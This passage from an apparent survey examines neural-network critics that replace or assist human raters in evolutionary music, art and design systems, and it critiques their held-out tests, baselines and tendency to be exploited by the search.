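He mentions no comparison with a constant guess, so the network's error of 7.16 is hard to interpret. If the listener's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 100, always guessing 50 would give an average error of about 25, and 7.16 would be impressive. If the ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9, always guessing the average would give an error of 7.2, and the network would have learned almost nothing useful. Ratings often bunch together in an interactive run, because later generations descend from tunes the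 listener liked.

How GP-Music bred its tunes raises another doubt. In the procedure Arnold describes, 70% of each new generation are unchanged copies of earlier tunes, 15% are mutations and 15% come from crossover. To choose a tune to copy, the program draws four at random and takes the one with the highest rating. In a population of 20, the best tune is among the four one time in five and is always chosen when it is, so the 14 selections for copying produce about three copies of it.

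If the run that supplied the training data used these settings, it started with 20 tunes and added about six new ones in each of the nine later generations. The 200 ratings would then cover only about 74 different tunes. Many tunes in the test half would also have been in the training half, probably with similar ratings, since one version of the interface displayed a copied tune's earlier score. For those tunes, the network could do well by reproducing the rating it was trained on. A fair test would have kept all copies of a tune, and preferably its close relatives, in the same half.

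Johanson and Poli also reported this error "after optimisation". If they used the test ratings to choose the network's settings, such as how many notes each unit covered, those ratings were no longer held out, and the error would be somewhat too low even with no duplicate tunes.

### Runs without a listener

The trained network then took over the rating in runs of up to 500 candidates over 50 generations. Loughran and O'Neill mention three trials, which produced interesting and pleasant music but were less consistent than a human user. Arnold calls some of the results good and others bad, and considers them noticeably worse overall than those from manual rating. Johanson and Poli themselves reached the same verdict. Arnold adds that longer runs did not consistently give better tunes.

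These results would be surprising if the network had been as accurate as its test error suggests. Suppose the listener's ratings had a standard deviation of 20 and the error of 7.16 also applied to new tunes. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, about five-sixths of a winning tune's predicted lead over the average would be real. With the same breeding proportions as before, the largest unattended run would have produced about 7,850 different tunes, roughly a hundred times as many as the interactive run. A search that large should have found tunes the listener liked more than his own winners.

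It did not, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The ratings may have been closer together, or the copied tunes may have made the network look more accurate than it was. The network may also have been much less accurate on the tunes that the unattended runs produced. The test could not have shown this, because both halves of the data came from one run that a person had steered.

The limits on length and rests must have helped by keeping the unattended search from drifting towards endless or silent tunes, but they still allowed a great deal of unfamiliar music. An unattended run also started from a new random population, whose descendants might have had little in common with the tunes in the training data.

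The human judgement of the results also has weaknesses. Three trials are too few to separate a real difference from luck, and Arnold notes that the results were not statistically significant. The researchers were assessing their own system and knew which kind of run had produced each tune. The comparison also favoured the interactive runs, because a tune could win one of those only if the user had rated it highly.

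A better test would have taken less than half an hour of listening. The researchers could have mixed the ten best tunes from unattended runs with the ten best from interactive runs, hidden their origin, and asked the original listener to rate all 20 from 1 to 100. The difference between the network's scores and the new ratings would have shown how much the network overrated the tunes it scored highest. Ratings from other people would have shown whether the problem was specific to one listener's taste.

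### Critics trained on examples

Other researchers trained their networks on examples of music instead of ratings. The earliest such system was NEUROGEN, which Gibson and Byrne described in 1991 and which Loughran and O'Neill list as NUREGEN. It composed four bars of four-part harmony in C major from three chords. According to Biles, it first evolved a rhythm, using one network to evaluate it, and then added pitches, using one network for intervals and another for structure. Simple rules supplied the harmony. The user provided the training examples. Gibson and Byrne acknowledged that the system could produce "pseudo compositions" within these narrow limits.

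Burton and Vladimirova evolved rhythms using a network that groups similar patterns without any ratings. A candidate's score depended on how closely it resembled an appropriate group. When a rhythm fit no existing group, the network could create a new one, which they considered an advantage over other types of network. This at least identifies the rhythm as unfamiliar, whereas an ordinary rating network scores it like any other. But resemblance to known rhythms is only a rough guide to whether people will enjoy a new one.

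Lee Spector and Adam Alpern of Hampshire College evolved programs that answer four bars of jazz with four bars of their own. Their first system scored the answers on five criteria taken from the jazz literature, including rhythmic coherence and a balance between new and familiar notes. Loughran and O'Neill recount that the highest-scoring melodies were not the ones Spector and Alpern liked best. The criteria were explicit rules, so there was no training data to overfit and there were no noisy ratings to reproduce. A search can exploit any score that captures only part of what people like, whether the score is learned or written by hand. Biles mentions a similar case, in which Papadopoulos and Wiggins evolved blues choruses using a fixed formula with eight features, and the best-sounding result was one that a person had edited.

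The later system, from Spector and Alpern's *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, used a neural network as critic. The network learned from a collection of existing music to recognise plausible continuations of a jazz melody. It had 192 inputs, 96 hidden units and two outputs. If its layers were fully connected, it had more than 18,000 weights, far more than GP-Music's rater. It also learned a different task from that rater, because a plausible continuation can still be dull.

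Spector and Alpern got their best results from a hybrid critic that combined the neural network with the written criteria. They were judging their own music, so the evidence is no stronger than it is for GP-Music, but the improvement is plausible. Because the network was based on a body of recorded practice and the criteria were a set of rules, the two were likely to make different mistakes. A melody that exploited a weakness in one could still lose points with the other.

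## Evolved images: from raw pixels to pretrained networks

The networks that rated music took short inputs, such as the eight numbers of a GenJam measure, but a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. Researchers have given rating models the pixels themselves, a short list of measurements such as average brightness, or the output of a network already trained to recognise photographs. Models given the shorter, more meaningful descriptions predicted ratings of held-out images well. Only a few of the researchers then asked people what they thought of the images a search found.

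### Learning a user's choices from pixels

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to automate the kind of image evolution that Sims had introduced three years earlier. They wanted a network to learn a user's preferences from interactive sessions and then evolve pleasing images similar to those the user had bred. They tried five network architectures. According to Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, the input was every pixel of an image and the positive examples were the images a user selected in each generation.

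These labels require no extra effort from the user, since choosing parents is already part of interactive evolution. But the user only compares the images on one screen, so the best image of a poor first generation becomes a positive example, while a much better image that the user rejects in the twentieth generation does not.

The networks fitted their training images but did not generalise. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2008), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, report that the best configuration had a test error of 0.2, compared with 0.24 for random ratings with the same distribution as the training set. Random guessing is a weak baseline because the guesses vary as much as the true ratings do. If both figures are root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error), always guessing the average rating would give an error of 0.17, lower than the network's. Norton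 and colleagues describe the success as minimal and say that Baluja and colleagues blamed the enormous size of the input and the small number of examples.

A shortage of examples is a bigger problem when a network works from raw pixels, because images that look alike can have very different pixels. If a pattern of black and white stripes moves sideways by the width of one stripe, every pixel flips between black and white, yet the picture looks much the same. A network with a separate weight for each pixel has to relearn the stripes in the new position. GP-Music's network avoided this problem for melodies by sharing its weights along the tune.

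Better predictions would not have solved everything. Machado and colleagues point out that a network trained on images from interactive runs will probably lead evolution back to similar images. Baluja and colleagues wanted this, but it would disappoint a user who hoped for something new.

### Measuring the image first

Norton and colleagues credit Baluja and colleagues with suggesting that later researchers use selected image features instead of all the pixels. Machado and colleagues did this with NEvAr, a program that, like Sims's, evolves images from formulas. For each image, NEvAr calculates 41 measurements and passes only these to the network. Some are simple, such as the average and spread of the brightness. Others estimate complexity from how well the image compresses, or measure its fractal dimension, which is how much new detail appears at finer scales.

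The network had 12 hidden units and two outputs, so it had a little over 500 weights. With pixels as input, it would have had about 590,000. Most of the measurements also hardly change when a pattern moves sideways, so the network did not have to relearn the pattern in every position. But 41 measurements leave out much of what distinguishes one picture from another.

Norton and colleagues used 102 measurements in their program DARCI, which alters a picture so that it fits an adjective such as "gloomy". Visitors to a website describe images with adjectives, and a separate small network learns the meaning of each adjective. DARCI had 211 of these networks, with an average of about 33 positive examples each. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for a list of image filters that produces the desired effect.

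With so few examples, the networks could easily give high scores to strange distortions. DARCI's fitness function offers some protection because only half of the score comes from the networks. The other half compares the filtered picture with the original. A picture gets full marks for this half if between 20 and 57 of its measurements stay close to their original values, and loses marks if it changes too much or too little.

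### Evolution against a classifier

Machado and colleagues also trained their network to distinguish paintings from images that NEvAr had made, rather than to predict ratings. They repeated the following steps.

1. They collected 3,322 paintings by 14 famous artists. This "external" set stayed the same throughout.
2. They had NEvAr produce 3,500 random images as the first "internal" set.
3. They trained the network on both sets. One output, P, indicates how strongly an image belongs with the paintings, and the other, N, how strongly it belongs with NEvAr's images.
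4. They evolved a population of 50 images for 50 generations, using the fitness function 10 × ((1 + P − N) / 2)². An image that clearly belongs with the paintings scores 10, and one that clearly belongs with NEvAr's images scores 0.
5. They added the run's 2,500 images to the internal set, including those that the network had classified as paintings.
6. They trained a new network on the larger collection and started evolution again from the same random population.

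Evolution needs scores between the extremes. If every early image scored exactly 0, the program would have no basis for choosing which ones to breed. The researchers therefore made training ignore output errors below 0.3, which made the outputs less extreme and allowed scores to rise gradually as the images evolved.

In the first round, networks of this design misclassified only 0.6% of held-out images on average. But within four generations, evolution had produced an image that the network classified as a painting, which corresponds to a fitness above 4.9. By the tenth generation, the best image scored 9.5. This happened because the training data had a gap. NEvAr's random images tend to be very simple or very complex, while paintings are often somewhere in between, so intermediate complexity was enough to separate the two sets. Evolution soon produced images of intermediate complexity that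 were not paintings.

Retraining corrected this mistake, but in every later round the search still found images that the new network wrongly classified as paintings, even though held-out error stayed between 0.5% and 0.8%. From the second round to the tenth, the best image always scored at least 8.9 by generation 30. The search sometimes took longer after retraining, but not consistently. After ten generations, the best image still scored below 2 in rounds 5, 6 and 9, but had reached 9.8 in round 10. In round 11, the search took 16 generations to pass the threshold it had passed in four at the start.

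### Why retraining did not simply produce paintings

The evolved images do not necessarily look more like paintings after each round. Machado and colleagues explain why with an example that uses only two measurements, x and y. Suppose the paintings lie around the point (4, 3) and NEvAr's images around (6, 4). A network can separate them by classifying every image with x below 5.5 as a painting. Evolution might then produce an image at (0, 10), which the network would classify as a painting even though it is almost four times as far from the paintings as NEvAr's earlier images. After retraining, the rule might require x to lie between 2.5 and 5.5, but y could still take any value.

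The researchers argue that repeated retraining must eventually bring the images closer to the paintings, if erratically, provided that evolution and the network can always keep up with each other. Their experiment does not establish this. The styles clearly changed from round to round, but the experiment covered only 11 rounds of evolution, and 41 measurements leave many more directions to explore than two measurements do. An image could also match the paintings on every measurement without looking like a painting.

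Machado and colleagues then tested the networks from rounds 1 and 11 on images from other sources. The table gives the percentage of these images that each network classified as paintings.

| Images | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 paintings by other artists | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 947 paintings from a Google image search | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 278 favourites that students had evolved by hand with NEvAr | 18.0% | 10.1% |

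The first network misclassified the students' images almost 30 times as often as it did held-out images. The students' images were favourites, so they were probably less typical of NEvAr than the random images in the training set. Retraining reduced the error, but it also made the network misclassify more real paintings. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the network classifying fewer images of any kind as paintings.

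The researchers also trained networks on other sets of measurements, some without colour information and others with added measurements of five regions of the image. The next table shows how many held-out images the networks misclassified. Only the version with 41 measurements had guided evolution.

| Measurements | Round 1 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (brightness) | 1.60% | 2.38% |
| 31 (brightness and saturation) | 0.67% | 0.74% |
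| 41 (brightness, saturation and hue) | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 108 (brightness, with regions) | 1.66% | 1.48% |
| 186 (brightness and saturation, with regions) | 0.83% | 0.53% |
| 246 (brightness, saturation and hue, with regions) | 0.48% | 0.41% |

In the first round, colour clearly helped the networks generalise, but the regions made no significant difference. By the twelfth, the networks with 18 and 31 measurements had become significantly worse. All their measurements were among the 41 that evolution had been selecting on, so the evolved images now resembled paintings in those respects. The regional measurements had not been used in the selection and still helped to separate the two sets. A designer could therefore keep some measurements out of the rating model and use them to check what a search finds.

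### Labels of origin instead of ratings

The labels in this experiment record where each image came from, so they are certain, and NEvAr's images can be added to the next training set without anyone looking at them. If the labels were ratings, a person would have to judge new images in every round, and user fatigue would limit the retraining.

However, a network trained on these labels learns to separate evolved images from paintings, not to predict what people like. A beautiful evolved image counts as internal, so the next network learns to give it a low score, while a dull painting remains a positive example. The network also often misclassified a few works in the paintings set that were unusual for the collection, including a pencil drawing and a sculpture by Modigliani.

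Machado and colleagues mainly wanted a program that changes its style without human help, and by their own account it did. They did not ask whether people preferred the images from later rounds. They suggest replacing the paintings with images that match a particular user's taste. The external set would then carry information about preferences, but the user would have to supply enough examples, and the network could still accept images unlike anything in either set.

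*Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* bases its model of taste on users' behaviour. The researchers recorded how a set of aesthetic measures changed as users bred images in nearly 500 sessions with a simple evolutionary art program. They then used automatic evolution to try to reproduce those changes. This should be safer than maximising a measure, because the search gains nothing by going far beyond the values the user reached.

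### A pretrained network and one artist's scores

McCormack and Lomas (2020) returned to human ratings in *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics*, using images that Lomas had made as an artist. His program grows a single simulated cell into a form that can have more than a million cells, then renders it as an image. Twelve numbers control the growth. Over several weeks, Lomas bred small populations of these forms, scored them from 0 to 10 and used the scores to influence the next population. He also sorted them into categories such as "brain", "worms" and "mess". The dataset contains 1,774 images, 251 of them empty because almost nothing grew.

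McCormack and Lomas used ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on 1.2 million photographs, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers that represent visual features. They replaced its final layers and trained one version to predict Lomas's categories and another to predict his scores, using 1,421 images for training and 353 for testing. The network could already detect many shapes and textures, so it only had to learn how these related to his judgements.

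The network assigned 87.0% of the test images to the same category as Lomas did. When he re-sorted 100 of his own images without seeing the labels, he matched his earlier choices 97% of the time, so the network had some room to improve. About 50 of the test images were probably empty, and empty images are easy to recognise. But even if the network got all of those right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 85%. Its predicted scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.716 points.

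McCormack and Lomas also trained a network on the 12 growth numbers instead of the image. It got 68.3% of the categories right, and its scores had an error of 1.88 points. The growth numbers determine the form completely, so no information was missing. But at critical points in the growth process, a small change in one number can produce a very different form, and similar sets of numbers can therefore deserve very different scores. A good description for a rating model gives similar numbers to images that people judge similarly.

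Hand-made measurements predicted Lomas's scores reasonably well. Of the seven that McCormack and Lomas tested, a compression-based measure of complexity had the highest correlation with the scores, at 0.76. A prediction based on it alone would still leave an error of about 65% of the scores' standard deviation. That standard deviation should be at least 1.88 points if the network using growth numbers did better than a constant guess, which would make the error at least 1.2 points. The pretrained network was probably more accurate, but a model that combined all seven measurements would have been a fairer comparison.

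A single measurement can also be misleading at one end of its range. One of the seven compares the number of connected regions in an image with the number of holes. High values identified the "worms" well, but images with low values included both failed forms and some of Lomas's favourites.

The network's confidence was also a useful guide to its accuracy. It categorised more than 97% of images correctly in the half of the test set where it was most confident, compared with 67.6% in the least confident quarter. A program could ask the artist about the doubtful images and sort the others itself. However, these figures only apply to images like those in the test. NEvAr's classifiers also gave near-certain answers about images that had been evolved to score well with them.

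McCormack and Lomas tested their networks only on held-out images. They added predictions to Lomas's software, which can now map the expected results of different growth numbers and sort images by predicted category, but Lomas still makes the choices. The researchers suggest that such a network could supply the scores for automatic evolution, but they report no such run and say the method needs more testing in practice. Since the images all came from the same breeding process, some test images were probably close relatives of training images. The high accuracy therefore does not show how well the network would rate forms from a new search.

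### When a pretrained network does the selecting

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, did run such a search, although with a network that had learned other people's taste. They used NIMA, a pretrained image-recognition network trained further on more than 250,000 images rated by hobby photographers. An image generator trained on 81,444 artworks produced the candidates, turning each list of 100 numbers into an abstract picture.

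Hall and Yaman ran two versions of evolution for 25 generations from the same 15 starting images. One version used NIMA's score to judge the images, and the other used the average rating from five people. In both versions, the program mutated an image by trying 100 small changes in succession and keeping each one only if it raised NIMA's score, so NIMA also influenced the version with human judges.

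NIMA's scores rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers showed 31 new people pairs of pictures, pairing one of the best evolved pictures with a random one from the generator. People chose the evolved picture 49% of the time when it came from the NIMA run, no more often than by chance, and 60% of the time when it came from the human-guided run. The pictures that NIMA had selected were often blurred, with indistinct shapes.

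The search was much more extensive with NIMA than with people. Each person rated 375 pictures, while the mutations in one run required roughly 18,000 NIMA scores. In a separate test, 100 steps of this mutation did not reliably improve random pictures either. People preferred the altered version 51% of the time on average, but this ranged from 10% to 77% across individual pictures.

The comparison was small, with only ten pairs for each kind of evolution, and the random pictures were already fairly attractive, which left less room for improvement. NIMA had also learned from images unlike these abstract pictures and from raters outside the experiment. Its failure therefore does not show how a pretrained network would perform if it were trained on a person's own ratings of the same kind of image. McCormack and Lomas could test this by letting their network choose the parents for 25 generations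 and having Lomas score the results without knowing how they were made.

### Recent models of individual taste

Hall and Yaman's five raters sometimes gave the same picture scores ranging from 1 to 10. An average of such scores may not describe anyone's taste well. *PALATE* (2026) similarly criticises general models of image preferences for combining many people's judgements and keeping no lasting record of any individual's taste. A model of one person's taste still has few ratings to learn from, and recent work tries to compensate with information from other people or from large pretrained models.

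*Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) trains a multimodal language model, which processes both text and images, on users' past likes and dislikes. The model also learns "preference tokens", adjustable inputs that represent interests shared by groups of users, so that its predictions for one person can draw on the choices of people with similar taste. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) turns a user's earlier choices into a written explanation of what the user seems to like. The rating model uses this explanation to compare new images and needs no separate training for each user.

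*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes images using features chosen for each person. A language model interviews people about their tastes, proposes features in words and scores from 0 to 4 how well each one applies to an image. A training procedure then looks for the combination of features that best predicts the person's ratings. These features are easier to understand than the 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50, but trying many of them on a few ratings again risks finding one that fits by chance.

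High accuracy on simulated users is weak evidence that a model has captured human taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines several existing image scores and uses a user's pairwise comparisons to set the weight of each. It reached about 90% accuracy on held-out comparisons, better than the best single score. However, the users were simulated, and they preferred whichever image had the higher weighted sum of the same scores. The model could therefore represent their preferences exactly, whereas a real person may care about something that none of the scores measure.

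*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) uses ratings from real people, who move a slider to show how beautiful they find an image and how much they are drawn to it. In the search, a language model receives earlier prompts with their predicted scores and writes new prompts that should score higher. The researchers designed a user study in which people choose between pairs of images, which may be optimised for that user, for other users or for general rating models, or not optimised at all. If people liked images optimised for others as much as those optimised for themselves, the model would have learned what makes images more attractive in general, but not how to predict individual taste.

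## Design tools in which a person and a model share the rating

GP-Music's network and NIMA selected candidates for a whole run with nobody correcting them. Many design tools of the 2000s and later used a rating model more cautiously. The person kept rating candidates, and the model screened extra ones or rated a few generations in the person's place. In their developers' tests, several of these tools found good designs with far fewer human ratings. Some of the improvement came from better training labels and some from the person's regular corrections. However, many of the tests used a formula in place of the person.

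### Putting every generation on the same scale

People score candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a dress that gets 5 out of 5 in a weak first generation may get only 3 in a stronger second one. A rating model trained on both generations then has two different labels for the same dress.

Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping*, proposed a correction based on the candidates that survive from one generation to the next, because the user scores these twice. Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, give the formula:

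corrected score = new score − average change in the survivors' scores

Suppose dresses A, B and C survive into the second generation, where D and E join them.

| Dress | First score | Second score | Corrected second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D (new) | – | 5 | 7 |
| E (new) | – | 2 | 4 |

The survivors' scores changed by −2, −1 and −3, an average of −2, so the program adds 2 to every score in the second generation. Dress D gets a 7 and ranks above everything in the first generation, even though the user's scale stops at 5. If the next survivors' scores drop by another point on average, the program can add 3 to the third generation's scores to put them on the first generation's scale.

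The correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not account for changes in how much one point represents. Once all the designs are good, a user may spread small differences across the full range from 1 to 5, and one point then represents a smaller difference than it did at the start. Errors in the correction also add up. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point and three different designs survive each step, the total correction after nine steps has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Keeping more survivors would make each correction more accurate but leave room for fewer new designs. In a test on one function, Wang and colleagues got better results with two to five survivors in a population of 20 than with six to ten, and they chose three.

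Some programs don't ask users for numerical scores but have the same problem. In *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009) had users sort eight suits into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The program calculated a score from how long each choice took, assuming that people recognise the best and worst suits fastest. When all the suits are good, people take longer to choose and the scores come out lower. Gong and colleagues accept this because breeding only compares suits within a generation, but a model trained on these scores would need a correction.

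### Two tests of the common scale

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, evolution produced 200 candidates per generation, and a neural network chose the 20 with the best predicted scores. The user rated those 20, and the network learned from the corrected ratings of all generations so far.

The first test replaced the person with seven mathematical functions, which researchers often use to test search methods because they know where the lowest point is. The simplest, DeJong's function, adds up the squares of the candidate's numbers and is lowest when they are all zero. To imitate relative scoring, the program calculated the function for the 20 candidates on show and converted the results into five levels. Over 20 generations, the search with corrected scores improved fastest on all seven functions. A network trained on uncorrected scores also beat a search with no network, so part of the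 gain came from screening 200 candidates instead of 20.

This simulated user may exaggerate the benefit of the correction. If it spreads the five levels between the best and worst candidates shown, as a similar simulated user from Takagi's group does, its scale changes whenever the population improves. A person who sees 20 poor dresses may instead give them all a 1 or a 2, and such scores are already partly comparable between generations.

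For the second test, five women searched a database of 1,486 fashion images for clothes that looked "light", "heavy" or "energetic". Each used both the plain system and the one with the network for five rounds per word. Six other women counted the satisfactory images in each result, which gave 30 comparisons per word. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network helped, but their table shows the plain system winning by 22 to 6, 25 to 3 and 24 to 3. They probably swapped the table's labels, since four of the five searchers said they were more satisfied and less tired with the network.

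Even if the labels are wrong, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The six judges all compared the same five pairs of results, so the 30 comparisons were not independent. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would still win all five pairs in one of every 16 such experiments. The test also did not include a network trained on uncorrected scores, so it cannot show whether the common scale helped. Because every candidate was an existing fashion image, the search could not reach the kind of distorted picture that NIMA had favoured.

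### Turning choices into a score

Another way to avoid a shifting scale is to ask only which candidate is better. Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (interactive genetic algorithms), used these choices to build a "synthetic fitness", a score that a program can calculate for new candidates. The patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* describes the procedure as follows.

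1. The program shows candidates to the user and records the user's judgements.
2. It combines these into a partial ordering, in which some pairs remain undecided.
3. It turns the partial ordering into a complete one.
4. It fits a function that predicts a candidate's place in this order.
5. It uses the function to create new candidates.

For example, if a user prefers A to B, C to D and then A to C, the program can infer that A is also better than D, but it cannot tell from these choices how B compares with C or D. One simple way to complete the order is to score each candidate by the number it beats minus the number that beat it, counting inferred wins and losses. A gets 3, C gets 0, B gets −1 and D gets −2. This ranks four candidates from three choices, although B's position is partly a guess.

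Llorà and colleagues used a support vector machine for the function. Jin explains in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that this method ignores prediction errors smaller than a set tolerance. It balances the larger errors against the size of the model's weights, and small weights keep the function from changing sharply to fit a single example. This is useful when a user has ranked only a few candidates and guessed some of their positions.

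However, the chains that produce extra comparisons also spread mistakes. If the user later clicks on D instead of A by accident, D appears better than everything A has beaten. The choices now form a loop, with A above C, C above D and D above A, and no order can satisfy all three. *Methods and systems for interactive computing* acknowledges that no interactive procedure will find high-quality solutions if the user's judgements are inconsistent.

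### Learning to compare or learning to score

Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, tested two ways of learning from the same kind of choice. Their program, The Approximate User, shows a grid of line drawings from which the user selects the best. Picking 2 drawings out of 15 gives the program 26 comparisons, and it infers more through chains. A small group of neural networks then learns from these in one of two ways:

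- The comparator receives the features of two drawings and predicts which one the user would prefer.
- The score predictor receives one drawing and predicts its score. To create the scores, the program puts every drawing that has never lost a comparison in the top layer, removes that layer and repeats the process with the rest. Each layer gets its own score.

The program runs 25 generations of evolution between the user's choices, using the networks' ratings. The population is five times the size of the grid, so with a grid of 15, the networks rate up to 1,875 drawings before the user sees the next 15.

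A program simulated the user in this experiment, and its target was a square made of four connected lines. It scored each drawing on how nearly the ends met, how equal the lines were and how close the angles were to right angles, then multiplied the three scores. A perfect square would score 1, and a rectangle twice as long as it is wide would score 0.25. The program selected the best drawing and up to two others that scored within 10% of it. If nothing in a new grid improved on the previous best, it requested alternatives.

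Hornby and Bongard ran 250 searches for each method and repeated the experiment with an equilateral triangle. The table gives the percentage of searches that reached a given score on the grid of 15, with the average number of selection rounds in brackets.

| Target | Plain interactive evolution | Score predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 80% of the perfect score | 90% (32) | 88% (31) | 97% (16) |
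| Square, 95% | 44% (63) | 70% (43) | 96% (23) |
| Square, 99% | 3% (69) | 46% (46) | 84% (25) |
| Triangle, 95% | 100% (19) | 100% (7) | 100% (6) |
| Triangle, 99% | 70% (57) | 99.6% (13) | 100% (9) |

The paper's main claim is that the method is up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable than plain interactive evolution. These figures are for squares that reached 99% of the perfect score, which plain evolution produced in 7 of 250 searches. The average number of rounds apparently leaves out failed searches, since for plain evolution it falls from 74 at the 98% level to 69 at the stricter 99% level. The 2.7 figure therefore comes from comparing 7 successful plain searches with 209 successful comparator searches.

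The advantage depends on how good the result has to be. At 80% of the perfect score, the score predictor did no better than plain evolution on squares, although the comparator needed half as many rounds. A person who wants an attractive drawing might stop there. Even the comparator took 25 rounds on average to produce a nearly perfect square, more than the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi considers the limit for a human user, though it took nine for a nearly perfect triangle.

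In Hornby and Bongard's experiment, learning to compare worked better than learning scores based on layers, given the same kind of choices. The layers may explain the difference. A drawing that won a poor early grid and never met a better one stays in the top layer, next to much better drawings from later grids. The comparator learns only from pairs that the user has compared directly or through a chain of comparisons. Hornby and Bongard did not test the more common method of adjusting a network's scores until the differences between them predict the choices. Since both versions learned from selections, the experiment also does not show whether designers should ask users for choices or for scores.

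### How often to ask the person

Engineers have a similar problem when the true evaluator is a slow simulation. Jin mentions airflow simulations that take more than ten hours for a single design. He warns that a search guided only by a model will very likely end at a "false optimum", where the model's score peaks but the true quality does not. Jin describes several ways of combining a model with the true evaluator:

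- No control: the search never consults the true evaluator. Jin's examples include GP-Music.
- Fixed control: the true evaluator rates some candidates in every generation, or a whole generation at regular intervals.
- Adaptive control: the program consults the true evaluator more or less often depending on how accurate the model is.

Under fixed control, the program can choose candidates for checking at random or by the model's highest ratings. Jin reports that re-evaluating the highest-rated candidates worked best in a comparison of several strategies. This is plausible given the selection effect, because a true rating shows when a candidate is overrated and gives the model a new example to learn from. If the model's errors are large, a search on a fixed schedule can swing back and forth between the model's judgement and the true one.

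The programs of Wang and colleagues and of Hornby and Bongard both follow this rule, although neither paper gives it as the reason for its results. In both programs, the user sees the candidates that the model recommends and can skip the bad ones before they influence the next round.

The person can also judge only a small sample of the candidates. In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008), users rated representative candidates and the program estimated the ratings of the rest. In a method by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, the user picks a favourite from a small part of a large population once every few generations. They report a tenfold reduction in human evaluations, but they tested the method on Onemax, an artificial problem in which each candidate is a row of zeros and ones and its score is the number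 of ones.

Jin also describes a safer use of models, where they help create new candidates instead of scoring them. Programs usually choose starting populations and mutations at random, so a model only has to do better than chance to be useful. However, this may not save many evaluations.

### From human rating to model rating in stages

A dress-design program used adaptive control to hand the rating over in stages. It built each dress from a collar, sleeves and a skirt, with four patterns and four colours for each part, so it could produce 4,096 different dresses. It showed the user eight at a time.

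1. Human only: the user rates all eight dresses, and a neural network learns from the ratings.
2. Mixed: when the network's average error falls below a threshold, it begins to rate some of the dresses. Its share grows as the user tires.
3. Model only: when the user's estimated fatigue reaches a limit, the network rates everything. The population grows and the network stops learning.

The program does not measure fatigue directly. It estimates it with a formula that rises with the number of generations, the time spent rating, the share of dresses the user rates and the similarity of the dresses, since similar ones take longer to tell apart. Another formula sets the network's share of the work:

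share = exp[−(E / M) × (L − F)]

E is the network's average error, M is the highest possible score, L is the fatigue limit and F is the current fatigue. The network's share rises as its error falls and as fatigue grows. When F reaches L, the share becomes 100% regardless of the error.

This makes the last switch hard to justify, because the network takes over when the user is tired, even if its ratings are still inaccurate. Stopping its training at that point makes some sense, since a tired user's ratings may no longer reflect what they like. But the network then has to rate a larger population without correction.

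In tests with thirty people, the program reduced the average number of human ratings from 248 to 55 when the goal was a favourite pink summer dress. When the colour did not matter, the number fell from 112 to 38, but the estimated fatigue never reached the limit, so the model-only stage did not contribute to that result. The task was also fairly easy for a network, since there were only 4,096 dresses and the program's code for each dress specified its colours.

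The researchers also improved the mixed stage by choosing which dresses the network should rate. When the network rated the dresses most similar to those the user had already scored, and the user rated the unfamiliar ones, the number of human ratings fell from 112 to between 76 and 92, depending on how the program measured similarity. Only four people tested each method. This approach complements Jin's rule because it limits the model to familiar candidates, while Jin's rule catches remaining mistakes by checking the highest-rated ones.

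### Minecraft structures and long gaps between checks

In *FEFFuL* (Few-Examples Fitness Function Learner), Brandizzi, Fanti and colleagues (2021) let a network rate several generations in a row. Their program evolved Minecraft structures five blocks wide, five deep and seven high. It discarded structures with too much or too little empty space. A user then looked at up to 24 of the remaining structures per generation and marked the interesting ones.

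The network began training once the program had stored 512 examples. Because users reject most structures, the program rotated the accepted ones to create more positive examples and left out some of the rejected ones. The network then rated a few generations, after which the user rated one and the network trained again. The network resumed rating only if it was accurate enough on structures it had not seen; otherwise, the user continued. The user's checks became less frequent as the run went on.

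In a run of 100 generations, the user rated 29 and the network rated 71. Brandizzi and colleagues estimate that a person needs two to three minutes per generation, so the network saved two and a half to three and a half hours. But the user still rated more than the 20 or so generations after which the researchers say fatigue begins. If only structures shown to the user counted as examples, collecting 512 of them would take at least 22 generations. That would leave about seven generations rated by the user to guide the 71 rated by the network.

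The accuracy check was also weak. The network had to classify only 50% of unseen structures correctly, which random guessing achieves with two classes. Its actual accuracy stayed well above 80%, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing what proportion of the test structures users had rejected. If they rejected 80%, a network that rejected everything would also be 80% accurate. The test loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rose during the run. The network may therefore have become more confident about structures it misclassified, and the search used that confidence as the score.

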